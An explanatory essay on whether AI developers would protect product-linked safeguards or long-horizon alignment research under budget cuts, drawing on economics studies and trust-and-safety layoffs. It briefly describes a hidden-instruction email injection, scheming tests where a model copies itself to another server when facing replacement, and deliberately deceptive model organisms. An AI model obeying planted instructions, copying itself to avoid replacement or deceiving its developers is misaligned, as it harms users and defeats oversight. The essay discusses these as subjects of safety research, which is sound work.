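# Which AI safety work survives budget cuts: product-linked safeguards and long-horizon alignment research

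## The two kinds of safety work and the money behind them

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of aims nobody meant to give them. Much of it happens at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and a few others. They pay their safety staff from the same revenue and investment that fund everything else. If that money ran short, managers would have to choose which safety work to keep. A natural guess is that they would keep the work that helps sell the product and cut the rest.

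### What safety staff do

A misuse classifier is a model or filter that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how to keep a nerve agent stable in storage, a much smaller model can rate the question as a likely request for help with a chemical weapon and block it before the main model answers. A classifier can also make a false refusal, which means blocking a legitimate request, such as a pharmacology student's question about how nerve agents act on the body. If the user who asked about storage rewords the question forty times, the case goes to trust and safety, the staff and systems that enforce an online service's rules against abuse, and they may close the account.

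Reliability engineering is the work that makes a system behave correctly and predictably in use. For example, a firm might connect a model to its email, and a stranger might then send a message with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. Engineers train the model, and build checks around it, so that it reads the instruction without obeying it. A bank considering the same email assistant will want to know how well these protections work before it signs a contract. The developer therefore has to produce assurance, which is evidence given to a buyer, insurer or regulator that a system meets stated standards. Here, that might include an audit certificate and the results of tests with hidden instructions.

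All of this work is attached to a product on sale, and we call it product-linked safeguards. The other kind, long-horizon alignment research, is work that its backers expect to be most useful for later, more capable models.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings in order to explain or predict its behaviour, belongs here. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside one of their models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the chatbot brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. Nobody needed such a chatbot, but the experiment showed that researchers could find a concept inside a model and confirm that it drove the model's behaviour, which might one day matter a great deal if the concept were deception. A simpler tool from the same field is the probe, a small detector that is trained on a model's internal activity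 and takes little compute to run.

Researchers who study scheming test whether a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend while appearing to comply. In a typical experiment, they give the model a job in a simulated company, where it comes across a memo saying that another model will replace it. They then watch whether it tries to copy itself to another server, and whether it admits this when asked. Model welfare researchers study whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what to do if they might. Most outsiders find this the oddest of these fields. One result of this work is that in 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case such exchanges are bad for the model.

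Dangerous-capability evaluations fit neither group well. They test whether a model could help cause severe harm, and the results are used to decide whether and how to release it. For instance, virologists might write questions about rescuing a failed laboratory procedure and compare the model's answers with those of specialists. No customer orders such a test, but a launch may have to wait for its result. Work can also move between the groups, as when a probe that began as interpretability research ends up screening customers' requests. It is therefore safer to sort work by what the company is paying for at the time than by the technique.

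### The hypothesis, and who has worried about a crash

Customers pay for product-linked safeguards, usually without seeing them as a separate item on the bill. The bank will not sign without its audit, and the student who meets too many false refusals will try another chatbot. If that is right, this work has a commercial floor, a level of safety spending that a company would maintain because customers would otherwise leave or pay less. Long-horizon alignment research has no such customer. A finance department sees it as a cost centre, a unit that spends money without bringing in revenue, which makes it an obvious place to look for savings. The hypothesis is that developers facing budget cuts would protect product-linked safeguards and cut long-horizon research.

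These are two separate claims, and either could be wrong on its own. Customer demand may protect product safeguards less than it appears to, since a bank that cares about its invoices has little reason to pay for a classifier that stops someone else from making a nerve agent. Long-horizon research may survive without customers if founders believe in it, or if the people a company most wants to hire would refuse to work there otherwise.

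The hypothesis is also about proportions. A developer with 200 people on safeguards and 100 on long-horizon research might have to cut 60 of them. If it cut 40 from safeguards and 20 from long-horizon research, each group would shrink by a fifth, and the hypothesis would get no support. Cutting 15 and 45 instead would support it, because safeguards would shrink by 7.5% and long-horizon research by 45%.

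People who have written about an AI crash and safety have mostly been thinking of other people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made an early version of the argument in an essay on AI stocks. Todd noted that stocks often crash, and that the chipmaker Nvidia had lost about 60% of its value in 2022 alone. Based on the price swings option traders expected at the time, Todd put the chance of Nvidia falling by more than half within a year at about 15%. A reader replied that another measure from the same options market implied a chance closer to 5%. Spending on chips already assumed that AI software would soon earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a sell-off might start if revenues merely failed to double in a year.

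Todd worried about how a crash would affect outside funding for safety work. Many AI safety donors hold wealth that rises and falls with AI stocks. Their capital might halve just when other investments were falling too, and the non-profits that depend on them would have to cut projects. Advocates who had warned loudly about AI would look foolish for a while, policy would stall, and morale would suffer. The one consolation Todd saw was that a crash would probably come with slower AI progress, leaving more time to prepare.

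In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5, Leicht worried about policy instead. Leicht expected that if the bubble burst, the big developers would have lower valuations and less access to computing power but would keep their core work intact, while the experts who had told governments that AI would be enormous would lose credibility. Neither essay covers the safety teams inside the companies. But if Leicht is right that development would continue through a crash, what happens to those teams matters more, because the companies would still be building stronger models, with less money, and deciding how much safety work to keep.

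### The money in late 2026

By December 2026 no frontier developer had gone through a severe funding squeeze, and Anthropic was far from one. Its revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Its prospectus showed that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It then raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's directors also have some legal room to spend on things that shareholders would not choose, since the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits them to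 weigh a public benefit purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests.

OpenAI had about as much cash but a worse autumn. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales stretched out to a full year) was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its own expectations. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet, a little under three years' worth at that rate. It was also having trouble raising more. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, reported that it had lowered the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI responded that its annualised revenue from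 business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing fast.

If trouble comes, it is more likely to start with both companies' spending commitments. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that models run on, at roughly $800 billion. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the *Journal*'s findings, put OpenAI's at about $750 billion up to the end of the decade. These commitments equal about twelve years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace and fifteen years of OpenAI's at its November pace. The comparisons are crude because the companies made the commitments expecting to grow, but they show how much growth the companies are counting on. Anthropic was nowhere near Todd's trigger, a year in which revenue fails to double, and OpenAI's revenue had been flat for only two months.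 Still, a flat year would hurt either company because its commitments are so large.

Investors had already become worried about some of the firms in between, which build and rent out the data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early November, after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on new data centres, the S&P 500 index fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction (by convention, a fall of at least a tenth from a recent high). *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) described the damage to makers of chips and networking gear. Prices partly recovered, then dropped again on 4 December, when the news about OpenAI's revenue coincided with trouble at Nvidia over a late filing. CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, lost 12% that day, according to Deutscher, and its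 competitors Nebius and IREN lost 11% each. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years and that investors expected the US central bank to raise interest rates the following week, which would make borrowing more expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 4% on the day, so investors were distinguishing between AI companies.

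The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI investment "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. A developer could therefore run short of money, even if it kept all its customers, because its suppliers' lenders and investors had become less willing to fund them.

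### Cuts, layoffs, reorganisations and resignations

A headline that a developer has gutted its safety team could describe at least four different events. The hypothesis directly concerns only one of them.

A company can cut a safety team's budget without laying anyone off. For example, an interpretability team that loses half its share of the chips runs fewer or smaller experiments with the same people, and outsiders may never hear of it. A layoff usually saves money, but the company may spend the savings on contractors or software that do the same work, as an online service might when it replaces its moderators.

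A reorganisation changes which teams staff belong to and whom they report to, without cutting staff or money. If a company dissolves a group of twenty researchers who study scheming and spreads them among its product teams, the group's name disappears but the payroll stays the same. The change can still do harm, because a manager with a launch date in March will ask those researchers for different things than their old manager did, and after a year there may be little scheming research left. It can also help, by giving the researchers access to models and engineers they could not reach before. To tell which happened, one needs to know what the twenty people worked on afterwards, which the announcement tends to leave out.

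Finally, a resignation is the employee's decision. When a well-known researcher leaves in protest, the public learns something about the company's priorities, but the company hasn't cut its safety budget if it hires a successor on the same salary. Leaving the post empty is a cut, even if the company never announces it. These distinctions matter for OpenAI, which has broken up and regrouped several safety teams since 2023. The company was growing fast during that time, so those changes are at best indirect evidence of what it would do when short of money.

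Companies do not publish their safety budgets, so outsiders cannot see which work survives by comparing budgets before and after a cut. Even OpenAI's total revenue is known mostly through leaks, and Forlini noted that leaked figures from AI start-ups often follow no standard accounting method. A stock exchange listing would not necessarily reveal safety spending, because US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but not each team's share. Even a separate figure for safety would be hard to interpret, because some work is both safety work and product work. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully is one example, and a company can label it as either, depending on the audience.

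That leaves indirect evidence of spending, such as staff lists, published papers, public statements and the terms that customers ask for. Some of these are more closely tied to spending than others. A paper may reflect a budget approved two years before it came out. If the papers stop, the company may have closed the team or decided that the results were too useful to share with competitors.

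## What incentive theory predicts

If money became scarce, managers at a company that cared only about profit would compare projects by how much they earn and how soon.

Money that arrives later is worth less, since the company could have invested it in the meantime and has to pay its lenders and shareholders for waiting. Managers allow for this by calculating a project's present value:

PV = return / (1 + r)^t

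Here t is the number of years until the return arrives, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company requires from its projects. Under this rule, a company funds a project if the project's present value exceeds its cost. When capital becomes more expensive, for example because lenders charge higher interest, r rises.

In an invented example, a developer is considering two projects that cost $10m each. One is a safeguard against hidden instructions in emails, which would bring in $14m from business customers after one year. The other is research on detecting scheming, which would bring in $20m after five years, when the company hopes to sell more independent models that customers would not otherwise trust. At r = 10% the safeguard is worth $12.7m and the research $12.4m, so the company funds both. At r = 30% they are worth $10.8m and $5.4m, so it funds only the safeguard. The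 research's expected revenue has not changed, but it arrives four years later than the safeguard's, and at 30% those extra years remove nearly two-thirds of its value. The research stops being worthwhile once r passes about 15%, and the safeguard once r passes 40%.

Long research projects may also face a higher r to begin with. Hall and Lerner (2009), in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, explained that investors find it harder to tell good projects from bad ones when the results are years away, so they want a higher return for the risk. A company could reassure them by explaining its ideas in detail, but its competitors might then learn them too. Paying for research out of profits is therefore cheaper. Anthropic, with its recent operating profit, can do this more easily than OpenAI, which was still burning cash.

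Competitors can also reduce the return. If they copied the scheming research and took half of the resulting sales, the $20m would become $10m, and the project would fail even at r = 10%. Hall and Lerner cite surveys in which copying an invention cost as much as 50% to 75% of the cost of the original, but safety researchers often publish their methods because they want other developers to use them.

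Most companies do not change their discount rates as sharply as in the example, where a jump from 10% to 30% keeps the arithmetic clear. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses about 7,000 statements that 3,000 firms made about their discount rates and cost of capital in quarterly calls with financial analysts. When a firm's cost of capital changed, its discount rate hardly moved in the first two years. Most firms changed the rate less than once every five years.

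If developers behave the same way, the case for cutting research gets weaker. Suppose the company in the example keeps r at 10% but has only $10m left to spend. It would choose the safeguard by a small margin. If the research were expected to return $21m instead of $20m, it would be worth $13.0m and the company would choose the research.

The firms Gormsen and Huber studied were mostly large and established, though. A start-up with eighteen months of cash is less able to wait for a return in year five, because it may not survive that long. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier developers, argued that these developers' managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that many of the companies are spending their money very fast.

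### Whom a safeguard protects

The email safeguard did well because customers wanted it for themselves. Suppose the developer is considering a misuse classifier that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons. It also costs $10m, but it returns only $6m after a year, perhaps through less bad press. It protects people whom a weapon might injure, and they are not paying for the product. The classifier is worth $5.5m at r = 10% and $4.6m at r = 30%. Both figures are below its cost, and no reduction in r, even to zero, would make it profitable.

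A penalty could make the classifier pass. If the company faced an 8% chance of a $100m fine without the classifier and no chance with it, the classifier would save an expected $8m. Its total return after one year would then be $14m, the same as for the email safeguard, and it would pass at both rates. The expected penalty would have to be at least $5m at r = 10% and $7m at r = 30%, so when capital costs more, a larger expected penalty is needed to get the same classifier funded.

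"Product-linked" therefore covers both safeguards that protect the buyer and safeguards that protect people outside the sale. Only the first kind is clearly paid for by customers. Computer security has had the same problem for decades. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* credits the economist Hal Varian with observing that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

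Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the point to AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). One of their examples was Volkswagen's recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Drivers want working brakes for their own sake, and this protects pedestrians too. A bank that pays for protection against hidden instructions likewise protects the clients whose invoices are in its mailbox. With a chemical weapons classifier, the customer's interest overlaps much less with the public's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace to its source.

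Penalties work badly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose there is a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10m, more than enough to justify the classifier. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss is only $1m, and the classifier is again not worth its cost to the company. Askell and colleagues warned that companies might give too little weight to extreme risks for this reason. This is a problem because preventing extreme harm is one of the main reasons for having misuse classifiers.

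Even safeguards that protect the buyer may get less money than buyers would be willing to spend. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. But the developer bargains over the price with each agency and receives only part of what it saves them.

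The effect can be large. Suppose the developer charges by subscription and captures half of the gain, and its safety training carries over moderately well to the agencies' own tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If the agencies also do some safety training themselves, the developer does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. Together, the agencies would pay for more training, but they can't because each bargains separately.

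In the same model, fines for accidents raise investment in safety, while a smaller market never raises it and often lowers it. So if a crash took away customers as well as capital, commercial incentives would probably support less investment in these safeguards. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, for which the market's incentives are likely to be even weaker.

### Which research has a business case

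Long-horizon research also varies in what it offers a company. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in each area of research on large-scale AI risks. Because some work stays unpublished, it also considered three incentives for the companies to work on each area. Research can improve a company's reputation, which attracts customers and staff. It can help the company comply with regulation. And some safety research also makes models more useful.

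They discussed these incentives in words, without giving scores. Their views on four areas were roughly as follows:

| Research area | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Few customers notice it, but it impresses technical recruits | Could help meet rules on explaining decisions, or bring such rules sooner | Indirect but possibly large, since engineers can improve what they understand |
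| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | Strong, since businesses dislike unpredictable behaviour | Strong in fields such as surgery and driving | Opens up higher-stakes uses, sometimes at a cost in peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | Good results support a claim to be safe, while a failure could embarrass the company | Strong, since governments increasingly ask for them | Preparing a model for the tests may show how to make it more capable |
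| Model organisms of misalignment | Little to gain, and the public may be alarmed | Evidence of danger could lead to new rules or legal liability | Little, because the models are simpler than the best ones |

Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for example by deceiving people, so they can study the problem and test possible fixes. The name comes from biology, where researchers experiment on mice to learn about humans. These experiments can create legal risk for a company when they succeed. If they show that a deceptive model stays deceptive after safety training, a court may later ask why the company sold its products knowing this.

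The comparison matters for the hypothesis because interpretability and scheming research are both long-horizon work, yet their prospects look quite different. A company short of money would have some business reason to keep interpretability, and almost none to keep building deceptive models for study. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Multi-agent safety is the study of harm that arises when AI systems interact, where it may be unclear whose system is to blame. Safety by design is the search for fundamentally safer ways to build AI, such as systems that come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour. Its rewards are too distant, and the safer systems might be less capable in the meantime.

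They expected companies to do somewhat more research in other areas that had few papers at the time. For example, they thought research on power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather resources and influence, would become more attractive if models began to show it. In the present-value formula, t would fall because the research would address a problem customers already have rather than one that might appear in five years.

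They also expected time preference to affect choices within a single area. Companies would favour reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, over debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges between them. The first method already worked, while debate might need years of research.

Delaney and colleagues were forecasting where companies would direct their attention while growing, not what they would cut. They also left out work on reducing risks from models already in use, so their analysis does not directly compare interpretability with, for example, running a misuse classifier day to day.

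Other writers have predicted nearly the opposite of the hypothesis. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argued that companies may avoid studying harm from products already on sale because the findings could put off customers or attract regulators. It cited, for example, the lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argued that companies give less attention to bias in deployed models than to alignment and pre-release testing. It said that studies of such bias will always struggle to compete inside a company with projects that more obviously make money.

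A company may be happy to sell customers protection against hidden instructions and still prefer not to find out whether its chatbot makes lonely users lonelier. So being close to the product does not always protect safety work, and can give a company a reason to avoid it.

### Why long-horizon research might survive

Some research pays for itself early. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, and it also made models much more helpful to talk to. In the invented example, suppose the scheming research gives engineers a debugging tool worth $6m after one year, in addition to its $20m in year five. At r = 30%, the tool adds $4.6m to the project's present value, bringing it to $10.0m, just enough to cover the cost. The researchers might then come under pressure to spend more time on the tool and less on studying scheming.

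Developers also have a reason to keep alignment research because cutting it could drive away staff. Askell and colleagues pointed out that employees at technology companies care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. Some engineers might refuse to work for a developer that had closed its alignment team, so the cost of the closure would include replacing people in other parts of the company. How much this protects research depends on the kind of crisis. If OpenAI were in trouble and Anthropic were not, unhappy staff could move. In a crash that hit every developer, managers would know that staff had fewer places to go.

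The people in charge may also care about safety for its own sake. Askell and colleagues treated the purely profit-seeking company as a kind of worst case, did not find it plausible, and warned that describing companies this way could help make it true. Delaney and colleagues were more doubtful. They acknowledged that concern about large-scale risks had been an important motive for founding all three companies, but they could not tell which research areas this would favour and thought companies might become more profit-driven as the sums at stake grew. They left values out of their analysis, although they suggested that Anthropic's values and history might explain its unusual interest in interpretability.

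Values matter more when the people who hold them cannot easily be overruled. According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's prospectus, a special class of shares gives the founders lasting control, so outside shareholders would struggle to force them to close a research team. The founders might still close one themselves. If they believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, they could conclude that the company's survival matters more than any one team.

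If 100 researchers cost $1m each per year, employing them for a decade would cost $1 billion, about an eighth of one per cent of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, so closing the team would do almost nothing to offset those commitments. But a company cannot easily get out of a signed contract for chips, so managers looking for quick savings may turn to salaries, one of the few costs they can still change.

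Research also uses compute, and how much that costs the company depends on why its budget is tight. If sales are weak and the company has already paid for its chips, some may stand idle, and lending them to researchers costs little. If a supplier has failed and chips are scarce, every experiment takes capacity away from paying customers.

Firing researchers harms a company in a less visible way. Hall and Lerner explain that at least half of ordinary research spending goes on the pay of highly educated staff, and that much of what a company has learned exists only in their heads. Companies therefore try to keep research spending steady, and there is evidence that some drew on cash reserves to do so in past downturns. This makes sense if managers expect the trouble to pass. Frontier developers spend far more on compute than a traditional research laboratory does, so they could also keep their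 researchers and cut back on experiments.

The present-value rule can undervalue research because it treats the whole $10m as a single decision. Hall and Lerner point out that a project with a small chance of great success may be worth continuing even if its expected return is too low, since the company can stop if early results are bad. Suppose the expected $20m return comes from a one-in-ten chance of $200m, and the company can spend $2m now and decide a year later whether to spend the other $8m. If there is a 40% chance that the idea still looks promising after a year, and a promising idea has a one-in-four chance of success, the overall chance of success is still one in ten. But the company saves the $8m in the 60% of cases where the idea no longer looks promising. At r = 30%, committing the whole $10m at the start loses $4.6m in present value, while spending it in stages gains about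 $0.9m.

A company that reasoned this way would keep small teams working on several uncertain ideas and postpone the expensive experiments.

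## What was cut in past downturns

In 2008 banks and investors largely stopped lending, and some companies had big debts to repay that year. For example, a firm with $100m in cash and $60m of debt due within twelve months had a much stronger reason to save money than a firm with the same cash and only $10m due. Neither had chosen its repayment dates with a crisis in mind, so economists can treat comparisons between such firms as a rough experiment in what a shortage of money does.

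*Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2024) makes this comparison for about 1,100 listed US companies. It uses Census surveys in which companies split their spending between research, which looks for new knowledge, and development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products. Within the same narrow industry, a difference in exposure as large as that between the two firms above was associated with a 14% fall in research spending. Development spending fell by 1.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Although development made up about three-quarters of corporate R&D spending, research spending fell by about four times as many dollars.

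If the developer with 200 people on safeguards and 100 on long-horizon research made cuts in these proportions, it would lose three people from safeguards and fourteen from research, much as the hypothesis predicts. But safety work does not fit neatly into the survey's categories. Inventing a new kind of misuse classifier might count as applied research, which aims at a particular problem or commercial goal, while running an existing one day to day is probably not R&D at all.

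About two-thirds of the savings came from labour costs, and the exposed firms ended up with fewer scientists and engineers. In 2009 they did not make up for the cuts. Over the next three to five years their patents drew 16% to 19% fewer citations, although the number of patents fell by much less. Hall and Lerner's point that companies try to keep their researchers seems to apply mainly to companies that can afford it, because most of the cuts came from firms that already had heavy debts or little cash. Anthropic and OpenAI did not look like those firms in late 2026 because they had so much cash. Their compute contracts could have the same effect as maturing debt, though, if the payments grew faster than revenue.

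Two findings count against the present-value argument as the main explanation for why research suffered more. First, the estimated cut to applied research was about 50% larger than the cut to basic research. If managers had simply become less patient, they should have cut basic research hardest, since it is furthest from any sale. Second, companies in the life sciences and chemicals, which often wait many years for a payoff, hardly cut their R&D, while IT companies did.

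Mezzanotti and Simcoe put more weight on competition. A firm that stops improving its products can lose customers to a rival within a year or two, while the damage from stopping research may take much longer to notice. The forthcoming version of their paper, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), supports this by finding that companies did cut development when other firms patenting similar technologies also had to refinance.

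This suggests that what an AI developer cuts would depend partly on whether its competitors are also short of money. If only OpenAI were short, it would probably protect its product work, because Anthropic and Google would be ready to take its customers. In a crash that hit every developer, that pressure would weaken and product work would be more likely to be cut. Competition also protects only the safeguards that customers compare, and few customers would compare chemical weapons classifiers.

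### Weak sales, tight credit and slow decline

A fall in sales does not necessarily hurt research. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, followed about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. In France, a bank must report within four business days when a firm fails to pay a supplier, and other banks can see the report before they decide whether to lend. Firms with no such report in the previous year put a larger share of their investment into R&D when sales were poor. In theory, this is because a firm gives up fewer sales by working on something new in a slow year. Among firms that had recently missed a payment, the R&D share fell sharply in bad years and did not rise as much in good ones.

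The typical firm in this sample had about 30 employees, and the measure leaves out much of what firms spend on researchers' wages and does not separate research from development. The French numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier developer would cut, but the difference between weak sales and tight credit probably applies more widely. *Did financial frictions stifle R&D investment in Europe during the great recession?* reports a similar pattern across Europe, where firms likely to have trouble borrowing held back most on R&D when credit tightened after 2008 and again in 2012.

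OpenAI had a flat autumn in 2026 but still had plenty of cash, so its situation looks more like a slow year than a cash shortage. A developer in that position might do relatively more long-horizon research, particularly if it had idle chips. Its position would be different if its lenders and investors reduced their funding.

Companies have also cut back on research without any crisis. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 4,068 listed US companies with the 452,297 scientific papers their employees published between 1980 and 2006. Publishing declined, most clearly in high-quality papers. Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes published less too. Meanwhile, large firms patented more. National statistics also show research falling from 28% of US corporate R&D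 in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

Arora and colleagues doubt that secrecy is the main reason companies published fewer papers, because the stock market and corporate buyers also came to pay less for a company's scientific capability, while the value they put on patents held up. Inventions still drew on science as much as before, but large companies had found that they could get more of that science from universities and start-ups, and that rivals often profited from the companies' own discoveries. For example, Xerox's laboratory invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft profited from it.

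A frontier developer could likewise close its own alignment team and read what universities and non-profits publish instead. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that in 2008, companies that already paid outsiders to do some of their R&D were more likely to cut research, which hints at this pattern. The approach would work badly in an AI crash because, as Todd pointed out, many of the donors who pay for outside safety research would lose money at the same time.

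### Safety when money is short

None of these studies separates safety from other work, so they can't show whether product-linked safety work gets the same protection as development. Industrial safety offers a better test. Companies rarely track their spending on it, but they have to record injuries.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces with the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation) relative to its assets, injuries in the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. The effect on injuries was larger than existing estimates of how much injuries fall after a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

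Debt might only be a sign of bad management, which could cause injuries by itself. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Swings in the oil price made some companies richer or poorer, and Cohn and Wardlaw looked at injuries in those companies' other businesses.
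- The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 hit companies that had a lot of debt to replace.

In each of the three events, injuries fell at companies that gained money or rose at companies whose funding shrank. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow moved the injury rate by an estimated 8% to 12%. However, the oil test covers only 19 companies, and in the credit freeze, the workplaces short of funding differed from the comparison group and their injury rates were already on a different trend. Still, the three events affected mostly different companies, so a single hidden flaw is unlikely to explain all three results.

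Cutting safety spending seems to have lost these companies money. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each extra injury reduced a company's value by about $99,000. They suggest that safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to prove to investors that the spending prevented any. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Like an engineer asking for a new valve, the head of a misuse classifier team may have to justify the spending to the finance department after a year in which nothing went wrong.

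An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, which seems to contradict all this. Cohn and Wardlaw point to the study's small sample, but they also suggest that companies may save on safety in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule. That is worrying for AI, because a developer could keep its audit certificates current while neglecting whatever the auditors don't check.

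The hypothesis is about safety that customers want, however, and injured workers are not customers. Airline passengers want safety about as much as any customers do. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7.4% lower. At early-1980s accident rates, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was even stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so it does not merely reflect some airlines having better managers.

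The effect seemed to come mostly from small carriers, where a margin one percentage point higher went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents (hazardous events that stopped short of serious harm). Among the largest airlines, Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents. They may have been able to borrow more easily, or the aviation regulator may have watched them more closely and left them less room to economise. Frontier developers are also big companies, which is encouraging if size itself protected the large airlines, but much less so if regulators did.

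BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis that complicates the picture. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were far above or far below their targets. Airlines that were 10% off target in either direction had a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen did not think that managers deliberately traded safety for a financial target, but the result suggests that risk may be highest when a company is close to its target and small savings could decide whether it gets there. A newly listed AI developer might be more exposed to this risk in an ordinary quarter than in an obvious crisis, when it would be under closer scrutiny.

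Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that US metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules when the price of their metal rose. When metal is expensive, an hour spent on a safety check costs more in lost sales. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of production. A dangerous-capability evaluation that delays a launch by two weeks likewise costs a developer more when sales are booming. If a funding squeeze came with weak demand, the developer would therefore have less money for the evaluation but would also lose less by waiting for it.

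### The trust and safety layoffs

Social media companies are the nearest precedent for misuse safeguards, because their trust and safety staff do much the same work as a frontier developer's misuse team. From late 2022, the large technology companies laid off more staff than they ever had before. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the industry cut nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and more than 101,000 in the first months of 2023.

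Twitter came closest to a funding squeeze. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 in a deal that left the company with about $13 billion of debt, and he soon fired half of its 8,000 employees. According to CNBC figures repeated in Raw Story's *Fact checking on social media is becoming a thing of the past*, the company laid off 15% of its trust and safety department that November. It also laid off all but one member of its ethical AI team, which had studied problems such as bias in Twitter's algorithms.

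These numbers fit the hypothesis better than Twitter's reputation would suggest. At that point, Twitter had cut half its staff but only 15% of the people who dealt with abuse day to day. It had cut nearly all the researchers, but the ethical AI team was small and Musk had little sympathy for its work, so its fate is weak evidence.

That protection did not last. In January 2023, *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported another round of cuts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later used its legal powers to make the company, by then called X, give exact figures, which it published in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. After the takeover, trust and safety staff fell by 30% worldwide, directly employed moderators by 52%, and trust and safety engineers by 80%. X told eSafety that it had no full-time staff dedicated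 to hateful conduct, although broader teams worked on it.

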